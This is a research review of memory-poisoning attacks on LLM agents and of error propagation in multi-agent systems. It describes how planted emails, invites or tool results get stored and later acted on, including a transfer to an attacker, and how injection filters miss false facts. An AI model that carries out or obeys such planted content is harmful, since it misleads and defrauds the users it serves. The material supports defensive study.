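When an agent has memory, planted content can affect later tasks. Suppose an attacker emails an assistant to say that Dave has a new address. The harm comes only later, when the user asks the assistant to write to Dave. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) uses almost this example.

The agent first has to write the claim to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues) distinguishes four ways this happens. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy of saving useful facts, condense a long session into a summary, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires text that looks like a command, so a planted record can read like ordinary office news.

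When storing a record, the memory system may shorten it, merge it with other records or link it to them. Current systems have no robust way to track where a record came from, so the agent may later treat a stranger's claim as its own knowledge.

At the next request, the system looks for relevant records. A common method converts the request $q$ and each stored record $m$ into lists of numbers, $E(q)$ and $E(m)$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then retrieves the $k$ records with the highest similarity:

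$$\text{similarity}(q, m) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(m)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert \, \lVert E(m)\rVert}$$

With $k = 5$, only five saved records reach the model, so a false record of Dave's address may be left out in favor of other records about him. If it is included, the model may use the false address, ignore it or detect a conflict with an older one.

The probability of harm on a given request is the product of three factors:

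$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Published success rates can refer to any one of these factors or a combination, so rates of 98% in one study and 5% in another may not conflict.

### Rates of success from 2025 to 2026

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker needs only to send ordinary queries to an agent whose memory many people share, and tries to make the agent confuse two things when someone else asks about one of them. In a medical system, a request about one patient might return another patient's records.

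The tests covered agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the injections succeeded, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim produced the planted reasoning. The rate for later queries ranged from 57% on one medical dataset to 99% for shopping with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated requests hardly changed, except on the general questions, where it dropped by about 10 points. An operator who checked only whether the agent still worked might therefore miss the injections.

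In MPBench, a June 2026 benchmark by Dash and colleagues, the attacker only plants text for the agent to read and does not need an account. The researchers ran its 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they checked whether the agent had saved the planted content. If it had, they opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the content affected the response.

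| Planted text | Stored, OpenClaw | Affected a later session once stored, OpenClaw | Stored, HERMES | Affected a later session once stored, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An instruction that depends on a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated so that it survives in a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
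| A false fact presented as ordinary information | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false account of an earlier success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A task that the agent saves as a procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both used the same underlying model, so the gap must come from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and puts its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, which makes it better at remembering but also easier to poison. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

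A month later, Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) on four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). In 16 scenarios, an attacker sent an email or a calendar invitation. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL was the least vulnerable to this attack, with rates of 28% to 63%. It saves records of past attempts rather than facts, and Torres and colleagues think models treat these records as examples rather than settled truth. But ExpeL was by far the worst at resisting standard prompt injection, following explicit commands hidden in outside text 92% of the time.

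In these experiments, the later request was one that the planted record was meant to affect. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent carry on with a series of ordinary tasks. They planted text in one tool result, once, and tracked it for up to 60 sessions. The benchmark has 155 such series, covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. It includes five memory systems (A-Mem, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora). The goals of the planted text included a $10 transfer to the attacker and a recommendation for a particular hotel.

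With GPT-5.6-Luna and a basic version of the planted text, four of the five systems stored the text at least 97% of the time, and Mem0 stored it 61% of the time. The systems differed more at retrieval, where A-Mem returned planted content on 90% of later tasks and Graphiti on 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but the short facts it retrieves about how things are related left out the instruction. Even when planted content reached the model, the model acted on it only about a quarter of the time or less. Overall, the attacker succeeded on 8% to 21% of later tasks.

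Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues then used another model to adapt the text to each memory system, which raised these rates to between 9% and 46%. The adapted text also produced more copies of itself. When an agent follows a planted instruction, it may save an account of what it did, which becomes a new record with the same content. Among tasks that retrieved planted content, an average of 28% retrieved at least one such copy with the basic text, compared with 50% with the adapted text. The researchers suggest that several matching records can make an instruction look like an established rule. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the agent's earlier behaviour reaches it through memory.

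Storage and retrieval alone predict harm poorly, because models differ in how often they act on the same record. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the adapted text on every later task, but the agent acted on it only 15% of the time. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta returned the text less often (72%), but the agent acted on it more often (46%).

### Does an empty memory inflate the rates?

A planted record has no competition in an empty memory. Dong and colleagues started two of their agents with no records and the third with four, although they then mixed the attacker's queries with 30 to 50 harmless ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* repeated the medical attack, first with nothing else in memory and then with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. With the legitimate records present, success fell from 62% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to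 zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

This drop is large, but it comes from a single pair of patients and only two planted records. The agent also chose its records by counting how many characters differed from the request, which favors short, similarly worded queries. Dong and colleagues' own tests were less reassuring. As they increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one medical dataset, but only from 96% to 89% on another, and it stayed at about 98% on the shopping site. They think the first dataset differed because its queries are short and alike, so harmless records crowd out the planted ones.

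*MemoryDojo* offers the best comparison because it varies what is in memory before the attack. The table shows how often GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted on later tasks. In the first two columns, all the tasks are of one kind and the planted text is the adapted version. The last two columns use a single mixed series of tasks, with and without about 48 earlier conversations in memory.

| Memory system | One kind of task, planted in the first session | One kind of task, planted halfway | Mixed tasks, empty memory | Mixed tasks, memory full of earlier conversations |
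|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 44.0% | 31.9% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 23.4% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

On mixed tasks, starting with an empty memory raised the average rate from 2.8% to 8.0%. The rate changed most for Letta, which keeps a small block of core memory always in the model's context. A record planted early can enter that block and stay for dozens of sessions, but it is apparently less likely to get in when other material already fills the block. For Mem0, planting the text halfway through made no clear difference.

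A low success rate per task can still add up over many tasks. With Memora and a full memory, the attack succeeded on only 5.3% of later tasks, but it succeeded at least once in 45% of the task series. A real assistant may handle thousands of requests, which would give the attack more chances, although planted records tended to surface less often over time.

The number of harmless records probably matters less than what they are about. Torres and colleagues filled each memory with a simulated five-day working week and still found that about 60% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), 360 false memories made up only 1.2% of the store but cut accuracy on 120 questions from 85% to 30%. There were three for each question, so they were a large share of what the store contained on that topic. An attacker who knows what a user will ask about can therefore be effective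 even when the memory holds many harmless records.

Other features of these experiments probably inflate the rates. Torres and colleagues' attackers wrote with a particular later request in mind, and MPBench's second session is always on a related subject. For email, chat and web pages, MPBench also pastes the planted text next to the user's request, under a label marking it as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it. Dong and colleagues' attack needs a memory that several users share. However, most of the tests used fixed text, which probably lowers the rates, since the adapted versions in *MemoryDojo* show that a more determined attacker can do better.

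### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to reuse prompt-injection filters, but these are poor at spotting false information. Dash and colleagues tested four. The best was PromptArmor, which uses a 70B model to look for injected instructions. It caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experiences. CommandSans caught 52% of the attacks but also flagged 45% of harmless inputs, which would make an assistant almost useless. Retraining it on memory attacks reduced the false alarms to 9%, but it still missed 39% of the attacks.

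Torres and colleagues found an even bigger gap when they used PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model, where it detected 85% of their attacks when the text gave orders and 6% when it made false statements or polite requests. *Utility Under Attack* reports that a filter which caught 83% of indirect injections let all 360 false memories through. These filters check for commands, but a statement like "Dave has a new address" contains none, and whether it is dangerous depends on whether it is true.

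A model asked to look for anything risky can flag many harmless queries or miss many attacks. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen queries using a general warning of this kind. On one medical dataset, it flagged 123 of 135 attacks but also 34 of 50 harmless queries. On the shopping site, it flagged no harmless queries but missed 82 of 135 attacks.

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, judges each record before the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, a model gives each record four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, how much the record resembles an instruction $t$, and how trustworthy its source is $o$. The system then calculates

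$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad\qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

and saves the record if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$, so $V = 0.8$ and the system rejects it. But contact details have $t = 0.1$, which gives $V = 0.08$. Dave's false address would pass even with a reliability of zero, as long as the model considered it essential, because $U$ would be 0.6. With Gemini, this level still admitted 70% to 84% of the planted records.

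The strictest level adds a longer checklist, rejects any record scored as too dangerous, and has a second model check for signs that the record manipulated the first. With three of the four models, it reduced the share of planted records saved to an average of 15%, but Llama 3.1 8B still let 77% through. Combined with the check at retrieval, it brought successful attacks below 12% on average, or 20% with Llama.

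The agents lost little usefulness. For A-Mem, the score for how closely the agent's answers matched the expected ones usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04, and the agent chose the right tools about as often as before. Llama lost more because it also rejected many legitimate memories. The results are encouraging, but the attackers did not know about the defence or try to get round it, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* also scores how trustworthy records are, and reports that the cut-off was hard to set because a strict one blocked every record and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

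Scores based on content have a deeper weakness, which is that the attacker writes the content. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a planted record can earn a high trust score by sounding confident. It proposes limiting trust by provenance, meaning where the record came from:

$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{content})$$

If an unknown sender has a provenance score of 0.2, no wording can raise the record's score above 0.2. But true information from outsiders gets the same low score, and people like Dave do change their addresses. In *Utility Under Attack*, ranking memories by provenance could restore accuracy to at most 70%, even under favourable assumptions, compared with 85% before the attack.

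The copies in *MemoryDojo* also complicate provenance. When an agent follows a planted instruction and saves an account of doing so, the new record comes from the agent itself, so under a simple source label it would count as trusted. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* therefore tracks the content's origin through each trusted intermediary, so that a record derived from a stranger's email keeps the stranger's score.

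## How do errors spread between agents?

In a multi-agent system, one agent's mistake reaches the others as a message. If the email agent passes on the wrong address for Dave, the calendar agent doesn't have the original email to check it against. The damage depends on what the calendar agent does with the message and how many other agents receive it.

### What the next agent can do

An agent can adopt an error without repeating it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count a false claim as adopted if an agent's output states it or if the agent's conclusion would fail without it. By this definition, a calendar agent that invites the wrong Dave has adopted the error even if it writes only "meeting booked".

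The agent could also weaken the error by noting that the address may be out of date, or correct it by looking Dave up again. It could amplify the error, for example by turning "probably Dave's address" into "Dave's confirmed address". Or it could leave the address out, which removes the error but leaves a gap.

The arrangement of the agents determines who gets the chance to do any of this.

| Arrangement | Who receives one agent's mistake | What might stop it |
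|---|---|---|
| Sequential: each agent passes its work to the next | Every later agent, often with no other source | A later agent that rechecks the work |
| Voting: agents answer separately and the majority wins | Nobody, but the mistake counts as a vote | Correct answers from the others |
| Debate: agents read and criticise each other's answers | All the other agents | Criticism from an agent that has the right answer |
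| Hierarchical: a lead agent assigns work and combines the results | The lead, if a worker is wrong; every worker, if the lead is wrong | A lead that compares several workers' answers |

Voting works well when agents make unrelated mistakes. If three agents are each wrong with probability 0.2, independently, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most $3(0.2^2)(0.8) + 0.2^3 = 0.104$. But if all three read the same false document and each independently believes it with probability 0.8, the majority is wrong with probability 0.896, compared with 0.8 for a single agent.

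Debate lets agents correct each other, but it can also spread mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

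### One faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues compared these arrangements in an early controlled experiment, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first posted in August 2024). They ran six existing systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by altering a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages. The tasks were coding, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two chatbot replies was better.

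Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems (where agents talk as equals) and 23.7% in linear ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. If so, the protection comes from having more than one agent do the same work, and a hierarchy without this overlap may be no safer. The comparison also covers only two systems per arrangement. One linear and one flat system ran only the coding task, where errors did the most damage (a 22.6% drop, compared with 4.7% in translation), so the results may overstate the advantage of hierarchy.

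A faulty agent did more harm when it gave instructions than when it carried them out. In Camel, a two-agent system, the coding score was 25.3 with a faulty instructing agent and 29.3 with a faulty coding agent. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

Injected errors sometimes improved the results. The largest gain was 12.1%, for a GPT-3.5 debate system judging chatbot replies. In one coding example, the researchers added a mistake to a Fibonacci program that already contained one. A second agent noticed only the new mistake and asked for a correction, but the first agent fixed both. Huang and colleagues also suggest that an error can help agents break out of a repetitive discussion, which is a risk when they all run on the same model.

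Obvious errors can do less harm than subtle ones. When the share of altered lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because the other agents noticed that something was wrong. Agents also handled code with syntax errors better than code that ran but did the wrong thing.

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies together by telling every agent to challenge what it receives and adding an inspector that checks and corrects every message. In one linear coding system, a faulty agent reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies raised it back to 75.0.

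The remedies did much worse in a harsher test with GPT-4.1 mini, reported in *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026). Some agents stopped responding, and the researchers also garbled instructions and messages. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 1.6% on programs with graphical interfaces, and from 45.3% to zero on web applications. Unresponsive agents alone cut accuracy to about 5%. An inspector cannot correct a message that never arrives, so the drop was not mainly a failure to notice errors. Garbled messages alone left accuracy at 47.4% on the graphical programs and 14.0% on the web applications. Lee and colleagues' own system, which can replace a failed agent, kept 65.7% accuracy on the graphical programs under all the faults combined.

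### How a false claim spreads through a group

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a single false claim. Their equation has the same form as the two-state model of error and recovery, except that an agent's chance of slipping into error now depends on the agents it listens to. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + (1-s_i(t))\Big[1 - \prod_{j \in N(i)} (1-\beta s_j(t))\Big]$$

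Here $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, $\beta$ is the chance that one agent passes it to another, and $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The product is the probability that none of them passes it on. With $\beta = 0.3$, an agent adopts the claim with probability 0.3 if it hears it from one believer, and with probability $1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$ if it hears it from three. The formula treats the three as independent, even if they all got the claim from the same source.

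While few agents believe the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $A$ is a matrix recording who reads whom and $\rho(A)$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. In a group of five agents that all read each other, $\rho(A) = 4$, so the claim spreads if $\beta$ is more than a quarter of $\delta$. In a strictly one-way chain, $\rho(A) = 0$ and the condition is never true, although a claim can still travel from one end to the other. The condition is therefore useful for groups that talk over many rounds, but not for simple pipelines.

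Xie and colleagues tested the model in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and including a reviewer agent did not reliably prevent this. The best-fitting values of $\delta$ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

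How far an error spread also depended heavily on where it started. In CrewAI and LangGraph, where a central agent coordinates the workers, an error planted in the central agent spread to 100% of agents. An error planted in a worker spread to 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

Ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily than these rates suggest, because agents have good reason to trust their instructions. Bare false claims inserted as messages instead rarely affected the final result, although in one setting they did so 47% of the time. Disguising the claims to look credible raised the rate to between 77% and 100% in five of the six frameworks.

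Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. In their test, corrections at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and corrections at step 6 came after 3.9. This is weak evidence, because an error left uncorrected for longer will affect more rounds, and the measure does not show whether late corrections are less likely to succeed.

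The proposed safeguard sits between the agents and splits each message into separate claims. It records where each claim came from and whether anything has confirmed it. It passes along claims that follow from confirmed ones and returns any that contradict them to the sender, with the evidence, for rewriting. It labels the remaining claims as uncertain or, in its stricter settings, checks some or all of them against outside evidence.

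The safeguard's lightest setting kept the false claim out of the final result 89% of the time across three frameworks and three kinds of attack, and the strictest did so 94% of the time. Agents that only reviewed their own messages kept it out 32% of the time. The safeguard was less reliable in LangGraph, where one attack got through 23% of the time at every setting. The strictest setting also used almost three times as many tokens per successful run as the lightest.

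The safeguard had to block false claims to be effective. A version that only detected them succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 2% for no defence. The safeguard also used a knowledge base built by the researchers, so it may do worse on claims that no trusted source covers.

### Errors that fade along a chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026) found that errors can also weaken as agents pass them on. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent saw the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own version. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

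The researchers split each answer into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less factual support. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, indicating more factual support. But factual accuracy, meaning agreement with the reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

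The table shows what happened to claims between one agent and the next.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept as it was | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Right, but made wrong or removed unnecessarily | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% |

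The last agents corrected or weakened more errors than they amplified, but they also removed information. If an agent replaces a precise date with "in ancient times", the answer contains one fewer claim that might be unsupported, but it is less informative. This is probably why both scores fell. A single agent had an accuracy of 0.792, slightly higher than the three-agent chain's.

Some of the improvement also came from the choice of models. GPT-5.3 appears to have written first in every chain of the main experiment and Llama third, because each model's average score is identical to the average for that position. In a comparison of six orders, where lower scores are better, chains ending with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, so it did better at the end of a chain than at the beginning.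 Revision therefore seems to account for roughly half of the total improvement, and the change of model for the rest.

### Why errors sometimes grow and sometimes fade

Xie and colleagues followed one false claim and counted the agents that relied on it, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over every claim in an answer. That average can fall even when a few claims get worse, as about 7% did between agents.

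The kind of error probably matters more. A model that knows some biology can correct a false statement about photosynthesis, but it has no knowledge of where a fictional company keeps its data. Another difference is that each agent in the chains that weakened errors rewrote an answer to the same question, so it had a reason to check that answer. In a typical workflow, one agent plans, another writes code and a third tests it, and each may take the earlier work as given.

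The number of agents that receive an error also matters. In November 2026, Yu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* with six arrangements of agents, including sequential, voting, debate and hierarchical ones. They used three Qwen models, ranging from 9 billion to 122 billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They put errors either into material that all the agents shared or into one agent's input.

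Errors in the shared material reduced accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while errors in one agent's input reduced it by only about 2 to 4 points. This is strong evidence that groups of agents can tolerate one agent's mistake but are much more vulnerable to errors in material their members share. The largest model was the most accurate on clean inputs, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared material was wrong.

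### Predicting the spread from individual agents

Yu and colleagues also propose a method, called REPA, for predicting how an error will spread through a whole system from measurements of its individual agents. It has four steps:

1. Run the system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an altered input, keeping everything else the same.
2. Have a language model compare the two runs at each agent's input and output, scoring the differences from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues score four kinds of difference: factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the sources, and irrelevance.
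3. Repeat this on many questions and estimate how strongly each agent responds, meaning how much its output changes for a given change in its input.
4. Combine these responses along the connections between the agents.

For agent $v$, the model is

$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v \qquad\qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\, x_v^{\text{in}}$$

where $f_v$ lists the differences arriving from the original source and from other agents. The matrix $A_v$ describes how these combine into a difference in the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes the agent's response.

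In the simplest case, there is one kind of error, three agents in a row, and each agent's output becomes the next one's input unchanged. Each agent then has a single number for its response. Suppose these are 0.9, 1.2 and 0.7, and the first input has a difference of 0.5:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45 \qquad 0.45 \times 1.2 = 0.54 \qquad 0.54 \times 0.7 = 0.378$$

The first agent weakens the difference slightly, the second amplifies it, and the third weakens it again, so the whole chain passes on about 76% of the original difference.

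If the first agent also sends its message directly to the third, there is a second route, which contributes $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.315$. If both routes have full weight, the predicted final difference is 0.693. REPA does the same for larger systems by multiplying along each route and adding the routes together:

$$\hat{y} = C\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{L} W^k\Big) M B z$$

Here $z$ is the original difference, $B$ describes where it enters and $M$ contains all the agents' responses. Each multiplication by $W$ moves the difference to the next agent, $L$ is the length of the longest route, and $C$ selects the final answer. Swapping the agents in a simple chain would not change the result if there were only one kind of error, but it can with four, because an agent might turn an irrelevant remark into a factual error.

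REPA was good at predicting which conditions would change the final output most. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, where 1 means a perfect ordering, and it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. A simpler regression that predicts the final difference directly from the original one had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was much less accurate about the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26.

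To test repairs, the researchers disabled some agents in systems running on Qwen2.5-14B, making them return only a placeholder. A related calculation selects the agent with the largest decline not explained by the agents before it. Restoring that agent's instructions raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32. In a separate test, the method located the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. These are good results, but a missing answer is much easier to identify than a subtle false statement.

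REPA can also help decide which agent should receive retrieved documents. Compared with giving the documents to no agent, giving them to one selected agent raised accuracy on clean questions by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens.

The main weakness of a linear model is that it assumes an agent responds to a large error in the same proportion as to a small one. Huang and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since some systems did better when a message contained more errors. The model also sets no limit on growth, so four agents with a response of 1.2 would turn a difference of 0.5 into 1.04, which is above the top of the scale. Finally, each extra message can only increase the predicted difference or leave it unchanged, so the model cannot represent an agent that becomes suspicious when two messages conflict.

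A difference is also not necessarily an error. If the normal run was wrong and the altered input happened to lead to the right answer, REPA would still record a change. Another problem is that the model that scored the differences for the prediction tests had access to information about the planted errors, although it was instructed to ignore it.

### Estimating inherited risk

REPA needs paired runs, but an operator may have only one run and want to know whether to trust its answer. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for this case, which estimates the probability that each agent is wrong, taking into account how the agent responded to the messages it received.

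The method starts with a score $b_v$ for how doubtful agent $v$'s own answer looks, based on signals such as the model's uncertainty about its words. For every agent $p$ that sent it a message, a small trained network reads the exchange and estimates two adjustments: $\delta^{(0)}$ if the sender was right and $\delta^{(1)}$ if the sender was wrong. The sender's own risk $r_p$ determines how much weight each one gets:

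$$r_v = \sigma\Big(b_v + \sum_p \big[(1-r_p)\,\delta^{(0)}_{pv} + r_p\,\delta^{(1)}_{pv}\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Suppose the calendar agent has $b_v = -1$, which alone would give a risk of 27%, and the mail agent has a 60% risk of being wrong. If the calendar agent accepted the address, the adjustments might be −0.5 and 1.5. The total would then be −0.3, and the risk would rise to 43%. If it looked Dave up again and corrected the address, both adjustments might be −0.5, which would lower the risk to 18%. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, could not produce this decrease, because in its formula a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's risk.

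Ganguly and colleagues tested four-agent systems using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, on school mathematics, medical questions and web questions. They measured how well the estimates separated right final answers from wrong ones with AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the mathematics and medical questions, including the messages between agents raised the score by about 0.05 on average, compared with a method that used only the final agent's text. The gain was smallest in sequential systems (0.015 to 0.030) and largest when every agent could read the messages of all earlier agents (0.036 to 0.123).

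In sequential systems, carrying risk forward from earlier agents raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655, a real but small gain that still leaves the result far from reliable. PropUQ-MAS also did better in several tests with the 4B model. The new method works only after the agents have finished, because it uses each one's response. The adjustments it learns are associations that may not reflect what caused an error.

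### Classifying failures and finding where they began

After a failure, developers need to know what went wrong and where. A widely used classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its three broad categories:

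- system design issues, such as agents that ignore their task or role, or have no clear rule for when to stop;
- misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's message or drifting away from the task;
- verification failures, where agents check the work badly or not at all.

One mistake can fall into more than one category. If the mail agent has information that Dave has changed jobs but doesn't pass it on, the agents are misaligned. If no agent checks the address before sending the invitation, the mistake is also a verification failure.

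Verification failures may be the most informative. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' trajectories and found that wrongly approving bad work separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other kind of mistake. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Because half of those successful runs contained the same mistake, finding a MAST failure in a failed trajectory doesn't prove that it caused the bad result.

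The categories also depend on the systems that researchers studied. MAST came from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures appear instead, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could have done the job. Comparing the frequency of each failure across papers is also risky because the percentages changed between versions of MAST, as *Maat* (2026) notes.

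Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than naming the kind of failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this built from failures in 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, and a language model then had to identify both from the trajectory. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. The reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were not accurate enough to be useful either.

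Accuracy has improved since then, but the step is still much harder to identify than the agent. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) compares repeated runs of the same task to see which actions tend to accompany failure, and it identified the right agent about 58% of the time. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses a lightweight method that generates no text. It found the right step more often than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported higher step accuracy than the methods it was compared with on both parts of Who&When, but every method's step accuracy was well below its agent accuracy.

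This is difficult partly because a failure can have more than one reasonable starting point. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, while in Who&When the target is the step whose correction would have prevented it. If the mail agent passes on the wrong address and the calendar agent then ignores a warning about it, the earliest deviation is the mail agent's, but correcting either step would have prevented the failure. *DeFA* (2026) therefore also reports how often a method's answer falls within one or three steps of the marked step. Searching backwards from the bad answer is unreliable because an early error may cause a failure only after several agents have worked on it (*CoLFA*, 2026).

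A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this ambiguity by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 trajectories with a known cause of failure. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the data that help predict the answer from partial information. On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can find natural ones.

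## What do reasoning traces show that the final answer hides?

When a model reaches the right answer from a corrupted trace, it may have repaired the error, or it may never have used the step that contained it. Recovery rates count both cases as successes. But if the model worked out the answer from the question without using the written steps, those steps reveal little about how it got there. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer.

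### Repaired or never used?

The usual test of faithfulness goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). The researcher corrupts a trace or cuts it short and checks whether the answer changes. A change shows that the model was using the trace, but the result is ambiguous if the answer stays the same, for the reason above.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove part of this ambiguity by giving the model no chance to make a repair. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and measure the model's confidence in the correct answer at that point. Their measure of confidence is

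$$\text{LD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{correct}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}}{S}$$

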